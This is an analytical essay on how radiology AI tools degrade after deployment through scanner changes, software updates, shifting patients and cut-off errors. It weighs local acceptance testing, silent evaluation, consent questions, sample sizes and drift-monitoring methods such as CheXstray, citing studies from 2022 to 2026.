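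Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, found a similar effect with Google's mammography tool in England. It would have recalled 10.9 percent of women on a newer model of X-ray machine, compared with 6.3 percent on an older one from the same manufacturer. They then tested the tool on live screening at 12 sites in London, without affecting anyone's care. They had chosen the tool's cut-offs using mammograms from about 2016, and the live test began in late 2023. After two weeks, the tool's recall rates at the two screening services were 11.3 and 12.3 percent, while the first human readers recalled 3.8 and 5.3 percent.

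The tool's AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off, so a hospital that tracked only AUC would have seen no problem. When the researchers moved the cut-offs, the recall rates fell to 6.7 and 10 percent.

*The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning* found that, after an update to ultrasound software that measures tissue stiffness, some models performed well on the new images and others did not. A change of settings can also stop a tool completely. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes 17 AI tools that the Mayo Clinic built for its own radiologists. One of them, which processes brain MRI, stopped running because somebody had changed the description of a scan series and the routing software no longer recognised it. The team noticed when the weekly count of runs fell to zero.

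### New patients and new definitions

COVID-19 suddenly changed which patients were getting chest X-rays in hospitals. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (2024), Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues used 239,235 X-rays from a hospital group in Ontario to track a model for 14 chest findings through the first wave. The model's average AUC hardly changed. Software that compared the new X-rays and the model's outputs with earlier ones detected a difference, but with a delay.

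The drift may have been harmless to this model, but a problem with one of the 14 findings could also be hidden by the average. When the researchers simulated a change in the mix of patients from different hospitals, the average scores moved by less than 3 percent, while the scores for individual diseases were more sensitive to the change. They also note that a model that sorts X-rays into normal and abnormal might classify X-rays showing a new disease as normal.

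A tool's correct output can change even if the images don't. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, use the term concept drift for a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and what it is meant to predict. For example, if a hospital raises its minimum size for following up lung nodules from 4 mm to 6 mm, a tool that still flags 5 mm nodules will raise false alarms, even though the same flags were correct before the change.

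If a hospital changes the people who check its AI tool, the tool's measured accuracy could jump because experts can define disease differently. Documented cases in installed radiology tools are hard to find, but *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026) provides evidence of how far expert definitions can differ. A radiologist and two trainees regraded 50 knee X-rays from a public collection. Of the 25 that the collection listed as free of osteoarthritis, they called 14 borderline and five diseased. This was a disagreement between two groups of experts, not a change over time.

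### New versions of the tool

A more accurate version of an AI tool can give worse results if the hospital keeps the old cut-off. *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs* found that a newer version of a tuberculosis tool ranked patients more accurately, especially older men who had previously had the disease. But it also gave higher scores in general. According to *Beyond overall accuracy*, the median rose from 0.35 to 0.61, and specificity at the old cut-off fell from 45.8 to 23.1 percent. The new version would have sent 769 of every 1,000 people without tuberculosis for further tests, compared with 542 for the old one.

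Average results can also hide which patients gain and lose from an update. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran 117,709 Norwegian mammograms through two versions of Transpara, a tool that scores cancer risk from 1 to 10. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, and the older version to 87.1 percent. Of the 200 interval cancers, the newer version gave the top score to 89 and the older version to 90, but 23 cancers gained the top score with the update and 24 lost it. Both radiologists had read 20 of those 24 mammograms as negative. If a programme used a second reader only for mammograms with the top score, the update would have taken that reader away from women whose cancers radiologists were already likely to miss.

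Software updates are common. *From model failure to system harm*, a review from September 2026, cites an analysis in which 44.9 percent of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received a new software version.

### Changes in how people use it

Kelly and colleagues report that the radiologists' specificity in the London test had also risen since 2016, especially at one of the two services, so part of the growing gap between the radiologists and the tool came from a change in the radiologists.

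Hospitals' records of tool use can change for trivial reasons. At the Mayo Clinic, recorded interactions with a tool that measures body composition rose sharply because one new user had been clicking through its results by mistake while looking for those of another tool.

*Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) reports that clinicians' approval of AI results rose over 13 weeks, which could mean that the tools improved, the cases got easier or the clinicians became less critical. The most dangerous change of this kind would be radiologists gradually following a tool more often, and the automation-bias experiments were too short to measure that.

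### A doubling of missed cancers

Suppose a screening programme reads 20,000 mammograms a year and 6 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer, or 120 women. At 90 percent sensitivity, the programme misses 12 cancers a year. If drift lowers sensitivity to 80 percent, the programme misses 24, which is one extra miss a month spread across all the readers.

Suppose, unrealistically, that the programme hears about every miss at once and counts them each quarter. It should expect three before the change and six after it, but the counts vary by chance. If the average is λ, the probability of exactly k misses is roughly λᵏe^(−λ)/k! (the Poisson distribution). An alarm set at seven or more misses would go off falsely in about 3 percent of quarters before the change, but would go off in only about 39 percent of quarters after it. The programme would wait seven or eight months on average for the first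 alarm after the change, and would miss seven or eight extra cancers in that time.

An alarm set at five misses would catch the doubling in about 71 percent of quarters. It would also go off in about 18 percent of normal quarters, or about once every 16 months, and staff who have investigated several false alarms may be slower to act on a real one.

Missed cancers do not come to light immediately. Kelly and colleagues followed women for 39 months because Britain invites them for screening every three years. In their data, 336 cancers appeared between screening rounds (interval cancers) and another 789 were found at the next round. Norway screens every two years, and Larsen and colleagues counted interval cancers for 24 months.

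| Time since sensitivity fell | Extra cancers missed | Of these, already known |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 12 | 2 |
| 2 years | 24 | 8 |
| 3 years | 36 | 18 |

The quarterly count of known misses takes three years to reach its new average of six. Until then, the chance that the alarm goes off is even lower than 39 percent.

Most interval cancers aren't misses, which weakens the signal further. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) had radiologists re-examine the mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. The radiologists saw signs of cancer in 37 and none in the other 82. If misses made up the same share in the invented programme, and all of them appeared as interval cancers, its interval cancers would rise from about 39 a year to about 51. An alarm on the quarterly total with a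 false-alarm rate of about 4 percent would detect the change in only about one in five quarters. The programme could have radiologists review every interval cancer to identify the misses, but this takes time and they may disagree.

The problem is worse for subgroups. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reasonably precise test of a subgroup needs 150 to 200 cancers found at screening. (They say this would take 10,000 to 15,000 examinations, but at their own detection rate of about 8 per 1,000 it would take 19,000 to 25,000.) In the invented programme, a group that makes up a tenth of the women has 12 cancers a year, so collecting 150 would take more than twelve years. By then the programme would probably have changed its scanners and the tool several times.

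### Why incident reports don't fill the gap

Hospitals often rely on users to report problems. According to *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (September 2026), monitoring often consists of informal feedback, retrospective audits and incident reports, which may not reveal a new problem promptly.

In the United States, manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries connected with their devices, and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. A missed cancer enters this system only if somebody recognises that the earlier scan showed it, realises that an AI tool influenced the reading, and files a report. The original radiology report has a radiologist's name on it, so the miss looks like an ordinary human error.

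Suppose people recognise half of the misses, link a fifth of those to the tool, and report half of the ones they link. Only 5 percent of misses would then lead to a report. In the invented programme, reports would rise from 0.6 to 1.2 a year, and no regulator could distinguish that increase from chance.

Babic and colleagues searched the FDA's database of such reports and could link 943 from 2010 to 2023 to the 823 AI devices in their sample. Nearly two thirds concerned either a system that identifies microbes or a home blood-glucose monitor, neither of which reads medical images. The FDA's product code for radiology triage software, which moves cases such as suspected bleeds up the worklist, had two reports. The paper states that fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98 percent of the reports. This is hard to reconcile with its table, in which the four largest product codes account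 for 82 percent. By either figure, most AI devices had almost no reports. These counts are weak evidence of which devices are safe, since a device may have many reports because it has many users or a manufacturer that reports problems conscientiously.

All 943 reports also lacked the location of the event, and about a third lacked the date, so nobody could use them to find a fault that occurred at only one hospital or after a particular update. The two reports classed as deaths involved deaths apparently unrelated to the device. Babic and colleagues add that drift doesn't fit the FDA's idea of a malfunction. A tool whose sensitivity has fallen from 90 to 80 percent still runs normally, and any single miss could also have happened before the decline.

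*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, from September 2025, found adverse-event reports for only 36 of 691 devices. Manufacturers had recalled 40 of the devices, mostly because of software problems such as lost scans or scans sent to multiple patients. Users can notice faults like these without knowing the correct diagnosis. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports, 16 percent of which described actual harm, but warns that such data can't show how often AI harms patients. Published analyses also lag behind the reports. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, from June 2026, covers reports only up to August 2024.

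Making feedback easier helps only a little. The PACS-AI platform lets clinicians rate each AI result as they review it, with a short list of reasons if they disagree. Over 13 weeks at one institution, they rated 14.9 percent of the results. They marked 140 as bad, but nobody knows how many of the unrated 85 percent were wrong. Clinicians may also rate a wrong result as good if they agree with it.

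### Reports that agree with the tool

A hospital can compare the tool's output with the radiologist's final report without waiting for outcomes, but this comparison won't reveal any cancer that both missed.

The size of the error follows from the same quantities as the joint miss rate in the previous section. Let s be the tool's true sensitivity, f the share of its misses in which the radiologist follows it, and r the radiologist's own miss rate. If the radiologist accepts all of its correct alarms,

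measured sensitivity = s ÷ (s + (1 − s) × (1 − f) × (1 − r))

Suppose there are 1,000 cancers and r is 10 percent.

| | True sensitivity | Share of misses followed (f) | Cancers missed by both | Measured sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At installation | 90% | 50% | 55 | 95.2% |
| After drift | 80% | 50% | 110 | 89.9% |
| After drift, with more trusting readers | 80% | 80% | 164 | 95.7% |

In the last row, patients are three times as likely to leave with a missed cancer as they were at installation, but the hospital's figures show a slight improvement. Nobody could find the problem by studying the reports more closely, because the missed cancers aren't in them.

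The experiment by Baltay and colleagues offers some indirect evidence that the choice of reference standard matters. Fifty-one Hungarian high-school students looked for osteoarthritis in the 50 knee X-rays, with and without a deliberately imperfect AI model trained on the public collection's labels. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4 percent without AI to 65.3 percent with it. The independent panel considered 23 of the images borderline. On the other 27, measured against the panel's answers, accuracy rose only from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, which could be due to chance. Most of the apparent benefit came from the borderline images, where the AI led students to agree more often with the collection's labels.

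This doesn't show that AI-influenced reports mislead hospitals. The students weren't radiologists, the labels didn't come from reports written with AI, and the researchers found no sign that the model and the labels shared a tendency to miss disease. The panel members also agreed poorly with one another. On the 27 clear images, the benefit was small and about the same with the old labels as with the new ones, so the result depended mainly on which images the researchers counted.

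The damage could spread if developers train new models on reports that AI helped to write. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026), researchers repeatedly retrained models on AI-written reports of real chest X-rays. By the fourth generation, the models agreed with the original interpretations no better than chance, and their detection of pneumonia and enlarged hearts fell towards zero. The share of reports that called the X-ray normal rose from 40.1 to 95.2 percent. The paper also gives 95.2 percent for reports of a collapsed lung, which seems inconsistent because an X-ray showing a collapsed lung isn't normal. This was an extreme test, because radiologists correct many drafts before they sign them, but any errors they miss would still enter the next model's training data.

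### The case for checking before harm occurs

A hospital that relies on reported harm learns about a fault only after it has injured patients, and may not see a pattern until many have been hurt. In the screening example, the hospital would have missed 24 extra cancers after two years and known about eight of them. The women couldn't have protected themselves, because they had no way of knowing the tool had changed. The hospital could have expected such changes, because it buys the scanners and installs the updates. It seems wrong to wait for patients' later diagnoses to reveal faults when checking the tool's output could have found some of them within weeks.

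Sconfienza (2026), in *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*, similarly argues that where few people have the disease, as in screening, even a small loss of sensitivity can delay diagnoses, and that without audits a tool may stay in use while it gets worse unnoticed. He recommends ongoing checks with a named owner and rules for when to stop using the tool.

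The main objection is that checks take time, and patients may lose the benefit of a good tool while they wait. In a simulation by Kelly and colleagues, replacing one of two human readers with AI found 231 cancers that the two readers had missed, and missed 40 that they had found. In the PRAIM study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, screening with AI detected one more cancer per 1,000 women than screening without it. With the same increase, the invented programme would detect 20 more cancers a year, so delaying the tool by three months would leave five undetected.

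Suppose the delay might prevent the failure described above, with 24 extra missed cancers over two years. If all the cancers count equally, a three-month delay is worthwhile only if the chance of preventing that failure is more than 5 in 24 (about 21 percent). That is a high chance to expect when the tool has already done well in large studies. A two-week check would leave fewer than one cancer undetected, and would be worthwhile if the chance were above about 3 percent. Two weeks was enough for Kelly and colleagues to find that their cut-offs were wrong, although they had only recall rates, which can't show whether a tool has begun to miss cancers.

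Hospitals can therefore reduce the burden of checking by matching the check to the risk. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology*, from July 2026, recommends a comprehensive test after a hospital introduces a new scanner model, but a smaller one after an upgrade within the same model. The guide covers microscope slides, but the same principle applies to radiology. Hospitals can usually check an installed tool while patients continue to benefit from it. *Beyond overall accuracy* recommends testing a new version in the background and keeping a way to return to the old one. During the test, patients miss only the added benefit of the new version over the old one.

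The objection also depends on the tool still working as well as it did in the studies, which a hospital can't know after a major change without checking.

Matching checks to risk can fail because a change that looks small can have a large effect. After the Scottish machines received only a software upgrade, the tool's recall rate roughly tripled. The pathology guide's smaller test would probably have caught this, because it checks that the tool's outputs stay within set limits. But somebody has to know about a change to test its effects, and the Mayo Clinic's AI team learned that a scan series had a new description only after the tool had stopped running.

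## Testing a tool locally before patients depend on it

A hospital can look for faults in several stages before a tool affects anyone's care. *Ethical AI in Radiology* (Perkins, 2026) reports that Kicky van Leeuwen of the Dutch Health AI Register described a sequence at the 2026 European Congress of Radiology that starts with existing evidence, moves to acceptance testing and a pilot, and continues with monitoring. The sequence can be divided into five steps: a review of published studies, a test on the hospital's stored scans, a silent evaluation, a limited release and full use. In a silent evaluation, the tool runs on live scans, but its output is hidden from the people treating the patients. Local acceptance testing means checking a tool on the hospital's own scans, stored or live, against criteria set beforehand.

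*Evidence-Linked Radiology Reporting* (2026), which proposes a design for AI-assisted reporting, also requires a tool to meet criteria chosen in advance before it moves to the next stage. Without such criteria, a hospital that has already paid for a tool can easily find a reason to accept a disappointing result.

### Published studies

A large published study can include far more patients than one hospital could collect, so it is the best source of information on rare errors and small subgroups, but many products have no such study. HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026) reports a search for evidence on 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by December 2025. Only 2.5 percent were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three devices had an evaluation of clinical effectiveness.

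*A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found 131 studies of 36 products that analyse images of the eye. Seven products had no peer-reviewed evidence and eight had a single study. Researchers independent of the manufacturer conducted 38 percent of the studies. Only 27 percent of the studies stated the model's version, so a buyer may be reading about a different version from the one on offer. Even a good study of the right version doesn't show how well the tool will work with a particular hospital's scanners and patients.

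### Stored scans

A hospital can test a tool quickly on stored scans because it often knows what happened to the patients afterwards. By the time a mammogram is four years old, many of the cancers its reader missed will have been diagnosed. The hospital can also run competing products on the same scans.

*Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI* (2025) gives the example of a hospital that wanted a CT tool to have an AUC of at least 0.85 and required a local test, such as one on 500 of its own scans. A good AUC is not enough, because the tool's cut-off could still be wrong. A test on 500 scans can also give an imprecise estimate of sensitivity. If 5 percent of the patients have the disease, the test would include only 25 of them, and a measured sensitivity of 90 percent would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way.

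### How many patients a test needs

Only patients with the disease count towards sensitivity. The number needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected sensitivity, d is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 percent confidence. To measure a sensitivity of 90 percent to within 5 points, a hospital needs 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or about 139 patients with the disease. At a prevalence of 5 percent, it would have to scan about 2,780 people to get them. (Specificity is much easier. The other 2,641 patients would fix it to within about 1 point.)

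Each subgroup the hospital wants to judge separately needs its own 139 diseased patients. The last column below shows how many scans that takes if the subgroup makes up a tenth of all patients and has the same disease prevalence as the rest.

| Prevalence | Scans needed | Time at 5,000 scans a year | Scans needed to judge a group of one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 695 | 7 weeks | 6,950 |
| 5% | 2,780 | 7 months | 27,800 |
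| 1% | 13,900 | 2.8 years | 139,000 |
| 0.6% | 23,200 | 4.6 years | 232,000 |

A hospital can reduce the work by picking 139 diseased patients from its archive and adding a similar number of healthy ones. The archive still has to contain enough diseased patients, and for a rare disease this may mean using scans from machines the hospital no longer owns. If the hospital finds the patients by searching old reports, it will also leave out those whose disease the radiologist missed. A sample in which half the patients are ill doesn't directly show how many false alarms the department will get each day.

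A sample of 139 is enough for a rough estimate but often too small to judge reliably whether a tool meets a minimum standard. If the hospital accepts a tool only when the entire margin of error around its measured sensitivity lies above 85 percent, a tool with a true sensitivity of 90 percent would fail about half the time by chance. The hospital would need about 280 diseased patients for that tool to pass four times out of five.

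Small hospitals can't collect these numbers, but they can still look for large faults. For example, a hospital could test a tool on 40 patients with the disease and reject it if it misses eight or more. A tool with 90 percent sensitivity would fail only about 4 percent of the time, while one with 70 percent sensitivity at that hospital would fail about 94 percent of the time. A tool with 80 percent sensitivity would pass nearly half the time. To detect smaller drops in sensitivity like that, or to test a tool on a rare disease, the hospital has to combine its results with those of other hospitals.

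### Silent evaluation

A test on stored scans usually uses files that someone has selected and prepared for the tool. In a silent evaluation, the tool receives scans through the hospital's own systems, as it would in real use. *STEP* (2026), which describes software for such trials in pathology, requires the model to stay frozen throughout, so that the results apply to a single version. The hospital learns whether the right scans arrive, how long the results take and how many alarms to expect. *Artificial Intelligence, in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) points out that the hospital can also use the results to choose a cut-off or to compare groups of patients.

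Some faults are too rare to appear in a few weeks of testing. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* therefore calls for stress tests with deliberately difficult images, such as scans distorted by metal implants, before the tool goes any further.

The London test of Google's mammography tool was a silent evaluation, and it led the researchers to change the cut-offs. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes another silent evaluation in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). The team used the results to configure the tool and prepare the safety case that DCB0160, the NHS standard for managing the risks of new health software, requires.

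*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) gives the most detailed account of a failure. The model, built at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery for a blockage. It had an AUC of 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images. From August to December 2020, a separate research team ran it on new patients without showing clinicians its predictions, and its AUC fell to 0.50. The model had flagged all 523 kidneys in the test, 387 of which were not obstructed.

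The main problem was the file format. The original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files, and applying the same cropping and other preparation to both did not remove the difference. When the team also saved the new images as JPEGs before running the model on them, the AUC rose to about 0.85. The researchers had first suspected differences between the patients. The new patients were younger, with an average age of 35 weeks instead of 61, and more of the obstructed kidneys were on the right, but giving the model the child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The earlier test had not revealed the format problem because all its images came from the original JPEG set.

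The team retrained the model with the new cases and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC was 0.91. At the chosen cut-off, sensitivity was 97 percent and specificity 54 percent, so the model would still have flagged nearly half of the unobstructed kidneys.

Kwong and colleagues conclude that the final model is safe because its sensitivity was above 90 percent in every subgroup. For girls it was 100 percent, but the second trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls, so the true sensitivity could be as low as 54 percent. The whole trial had only 75 observations of obstructed kidneys, and these came from just 28 children because the researchers counted repeated scans of the same child separately.

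In all three cases the researchers adjusted the tool rather than rejecting it. That may not be typical, since a hospital has little reason to publish a paper about a product it decided not to buy.

A silent evaluation doesn't show how readers will react to the tool. *High Time for Pathology AI* adds that a silent evaluation can't directly show whether the tool saves time. But it is the last chance to measure how well the radiologists read without the tool. Suppose that 139 patients have the disease, and that the tool and the radiologists each miss 14, including four that both miss. If the radiologists kept finding everything they find now and accepted all the tool's correct alarms, only those four would go undetected. If they followed the tool in half of the ten cases that only it misses, nine would go undetected. The silent evaluation can supply the figure of four but not the figure of nine,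 which depends on how readers react.

### Consent and hidden findings

*A Research Ethics Framework for the Clinical Translation of Healthcare Machine Learning* (McCradden, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) divides research into three stages, each with its own ethical justification: exploratory work on data, silent evaluation, and a clinical study. For silent evaluation, Kwong and colleagues emphasise that the risk is minimal because patients get the same care as they would without the test.

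This is also the main reason for not asking each patient for consent. The NHS governance teams approved the chest X-ray evaluation as a service evaluation, partly because it did not change the existing workflow. According to the orthopaedic guide, American ethics boards are likely to use a faster form of review for this stage, though they must also consider bias between groups and whether the software counts as a medical device. Asking for consent could make the test worse, because the patients who refuse may differ from those who agree.

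Informing patients is much easier. *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that patients should at least be told when an AI trial uses their data and may affect clinical decisions. A completely silent evaluation doesn't affect clinical decisions, so the argument doesn't strictly apply, but adding a sentence to a form takes little effort. Hospitals that use PACS-AI, the Canadian platform on which clinicians rate AI results, disclose the use of AI in the imaging consent form.

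A harder question is what the hospital owes a patient when the hidden output shows a finding that the radiologist missed. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma discuss what should happen when an AI system's recommendation conflicts with what the clinician plans to do. In ordinary use, a radiologist who sees such a conflict can look at the scan again, but in a silent evaluation nobody treating the patient knows about it.

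Once a radiologist has looked at the scan and seen the lesion, the hospital knows about a missed diagnosis, however it found out, and should tell the patient. Before then, one could argue that the hospital owes the patient nothing extra, because the output is unproven and wouldn't exist without the test. Acting on unproven output is also dangerous, since 387 of the model's 523 alarms in the Toronto trial were false.

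Whether it has a duty to look is less clear and depends partly on the work involved. In the invented head-CT example, 50 of 1,000 patients have bleeds, and the tool has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent. If the radiologists miss five bleeds and raise no false alarms, and their errors are independent of the tool's, the tool will flag four or five of the missed bleeds and 95 normal scans. A second radiologist would have to check about 100 scans to find four or five patients who are bleeding. That seems worth doing, but only if it happens the same day. For a slow-growing lung nodule, a weekly check might be enough.

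These checks need not spoil the evaluation if the first radiologist signs the report before anyone compares it with the tool's output, because the signed report still records an unaided reading. The second radiologist can then look at the disagreements, correct the report where necessary and call the treating doctor. Since the evaluation may now change a patient's care, the case for telling patients about it is much stronger. If a hospital can't afford such checks, it should at least decide in advance which disagreements somebody will review and when. It would be hard to justify collecting a list of possible missed cancers and leaving it unread for a year.

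### A label before clinical display

PACS-AI is open-source software that takes scans from a hospital's archive, runs AI models on the hospital's own computers and returns the results to the image viewer. Six Canadian centres have installed it, although four of them use it mainly on past scans. According to *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (September 2026), a model must pass a silent evaluation and have a label before clinicians see its results. The label states the model's intended use, the patients it is suitable for, its performance overall and by subgroup, its known failure modes and the date it was last revalidated.

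One of the platform's heart models shows why the subgroup figures matter. DeepRV uses X-ray videos of the heart's arteries to estimate whether the right ventricle is pumping weakly. Its AUC was 0.80 in the developers' internal test, but only 0.55 for patients with a major heart attack caused by a blocked right coronary artery. That artery usually supplies the right ventricle, so the model was close to guessing for the patients in whom damage there is most likely. (The paper also gives an AUC of 0.83 for 82 patients with major heart attacks in a prospective test and 0.65 for such heart attacks overall, without explaining the difference.)

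A label can also be wrong, and a rule that only requires a label to exist would not catch the error. When the team audited its model registry, it found a label that named the wrong type of scan, several models without their trained weights, and heart-ultrasound models that lacked the software needed to sort the views. None of these had reached clinical display.

The team also found that different versions of the same programming library processed images differently, which changed the models' results. The team now supplies each model with 10 benchmark examinations, which a new site runs to check whether it gets the same predictions as the developers. Ten examinations are far too few to measure accuracy well, but they can show that the installed model behaves differently from the original.

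The platform's worklist shows the reason whenever a model doesn't run, so that clinicians don't mistake a missing result for a normal one. From 6 June to 22 July 2026, 92 of 607 jobs at the Montreal Heart Institute failed, all because the study contained no images of the type the model analyzes.

### Limited release

The first users of a tool can show how people respond to it while few patients are exposed. HealthExec quotes the group behind a guideline for early clinical studies of medical AI, who call it "ethically unacceptable" to go straight to large trials. For the CT tool with the 500-scan test, a second radiologist initially checked every case in which the tool and the first radiologist disagreed. This protects patients from some errors, but not from those the first radiologist accepted from the tool.

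A hospital can detect that kind of influence by withholding the output at random. *Evidence of a cognitive bias in the quantification of COVID-19 with CT* describes a hospital where software did this for half of the CT studies for about three weeks in 2022. Radiologists saw a notice in place of the AI analysis, so the same people worked with and without the tool during the same weeks. This method is good at detecting changes that affect many scans, such as longer reports or more follow-up recommendations, but much weaker at showing how radiologists respond when the tool misses disease. If the tool misses 14 of 139 patients with the disease, radiologists will see its false all-clear in only about seven cases, too few to estimate how often they follow it.

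Live use can also expose problems elsewhere in the hospital. Perkins reports an example from Susan Shelmerdine, a radiologist at University College London, of AI-supported triage for lung cancer. The share of patients who had a CT within 72 hours of an abnormal chest X-ray rose from 19.2 to 46.5 percent, and the average wait fell from 6 days to 3.6. After a month, however, staff complained of disrupted work, delays, false positives and frustrated patients. Their views were more balanced after eight months, but the pathway still ended in 2025. A silent evaluation could not have predicted the complaints, because the extra CT scans only happen when somebody acts on the alarms. Shelmerdine recommends having an exit strategy before adopting a tool and maintaining people's skills while it is in use.

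A hospital that uses the tool for all its patients will eventually have enough cases to study rare errors and long-term outcomes. By then, though, most readings involve the tool, so the hospital has little to compare them with unless it recorded how its radiologists performed before adopting it.

### Whether every hospital should retest

More than 20 of the 70 hospitals in the Netherlands have a tool that detects fractures, and each tests it locally first. Van Leeuwen questions whether this can continue, noting that doctors don't retest an approved drug or a new CT scanner on every hospital's patients. One reason to treat AI differently, she says, is that it is unusually sensitive to changes in scanners, image processing, software and patients. For the same reason, she considers a single test before use insufficient.

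The sample-size figures support her doubts. If 20 hospitals each tested a tool on 139 patients with fractures and accepted it only when the entire margin of error was above 85 percent, about ten would reject it even if its true sensitivity was 90 percent at every hospital. Combining their 2,780 patients would let them estimate its sensitivity to within about 1 point and examine some subgroups.

But a good combined result can hide a problem at one hospital, just as it can hide a weak subgroup. Melissa McCradden, who leads an international project on silent trials, warns in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that a tool may work in one hospital but not in another. She wants silent trials to become mandatory. Hospitals can't assume the manufacturer will notice a local fault. According to van Leeuwen, Dutch inspectors visited 13 manufacturers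 in 2023 and 2024, and none met the requirements for monitoring products after sale.

A mandate would be premature without an agreed method. The university says there are no formal guidelines for silent trials, and that some trials have used only measures with no clinical use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, likewise finds that methods vary and lack a common standard.

The two sides are partly talking about different tests. Repeating a full accuracy study in every hospital wastes effort and produces many wrong answers, so hospitals should share that work. A small local test has a different purpose, and the comparison with a CT scanner supports it. Hospitals don't run a clinical trial on each new scanner, but physicists do check it with test objects before the first patient. The equivalent for an AI tool would be a few benchmark scans, a test on perhaps 40 patients with the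 disease and a few weeks of silent running. Some of this would be repeated after a major change. No study at another hospital would have found the file-format fault in Toronto, but a week of local results would have raised suspicion because every kidney was flagged.

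## Monitoring a tool in daily use

A local test shows how well a tool worked at the time of the test. To notice a later decline, a hospital needs ongoing measurements that don't require a radiologist to recheck every scan. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9 percent of FDA-registered AI tools had a plan for surveillance after installation. In *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study from 2025, ten participants weren't monitoring their AI, because many of their projects were still at an early stage. Participants commonly compared AI results with radiology reports by hand.

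A hospital can monitor the scans that go into a tool, the tool's results, what readers do with those results, and what the patients turn out to have. The earliest of these signals are the least informative about the tool's accuracy.

| Signal | When it arrives | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Minutes to weeks | New scanners, changed settings, different patients | A loss of accuracy on scans that look the same as before |
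| Outputs | Minutes to weeks | A tool that stops running or flags many more or fewer scans | Extra misses that barely change the number of flags |
| Reader behaviour | Days to months | Results that nobody opens, growing agreement with the tool | Whether the agreement is justified |
| Confirmed outcomes | Days to years | Disease that both the tool and the reader missed | Patients whom nobody follows up |

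### Changes in the scans

*CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that monitors chest X-rays without using the patients' diagnoses. It compares recent X-rays with a reference set from a period when the AI model's accuracy was known, using the information stored with each X-ray (such as age, sex and view), a numerical summary of the image's appearance, and the model's output scores. The system measures how far each of these has shifted from the reference set and combines the results into one number. When the researchers simulated changes in the X-rays, this number tracked the model's accuracy.

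Merkow, Dorfner and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI*, tested an improved version on 90,581 chest X-ray studies taken at Massachusetts General Hospital between July 2019 and June 2021. Each day, the system compared the latest 30 days with a reference period in late 2019. The pandemic triggered the alarm about 27 days after the state declared an emergency on 10 March 2020. A 30-day window makes such a delay likely, because ten days after a sudden change, two thirds of the window still predates it. A shorter window reacts faster but gives noisier readings.

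The alarm didn't show whether the model had got worse. During the pandemic, the model became less accurate at detecting enlarged hearts and more accurate at detecting lung opacities. For pneumothorax, its accuracy stayed within the normal range, which was already wide. The stored information helped explain the drop for enlarged hearts, because it showed that the share of X-rays taken from front to back had risen from under 20 percent to over 40 percent, and hearts look larger on these.

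Accuracy may change without the monitor raising an alarm. Merkow and colleagues write that accuracy stayed consistently within its normal range while the monitor was below the alarm level, but their table shows it did so in only 71 percent of those readings for enlarged hearts and 82.5 percent for lung opacities. The percentages are consistent with a total of 97 daily readings, which would mean that accuracy for enlarged hearts was out of range in 28 of them. Much of the mismatch may have been delay, since the monitor took about 27 days to react to the pandemic, but the hospital would still have had about a month of changed accuracy with no alarm.

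Accuracy can also fall for much longer without a visible change in the inputs, for example after a hospital changes its rule for following up lung nodules. Soin and colleagues assumed that such rules stay fixed, so their tests don't cover this case. A monitor that compares whole sets of scans may also overlook a change confined to patients with the disease. In a screening programme with 6 cancers per 1,000 women, 994 of every 1,000 mammograms would be unaffected even if every tumour began to look different.

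Some monitors have the opposite problem and raise an alarm whenever a difference is statistically significant. Suppose women make up 50 percent of a reference set of 10,000 patients and 51.5 percent of the next 10,000. That difference is significant (P ≈ .03) but almost certainly harmless. Merkow and colleagues tried two monitors of this type on the same X-rays and got frequent false alarms. Their own system measures the size of the difference instead.

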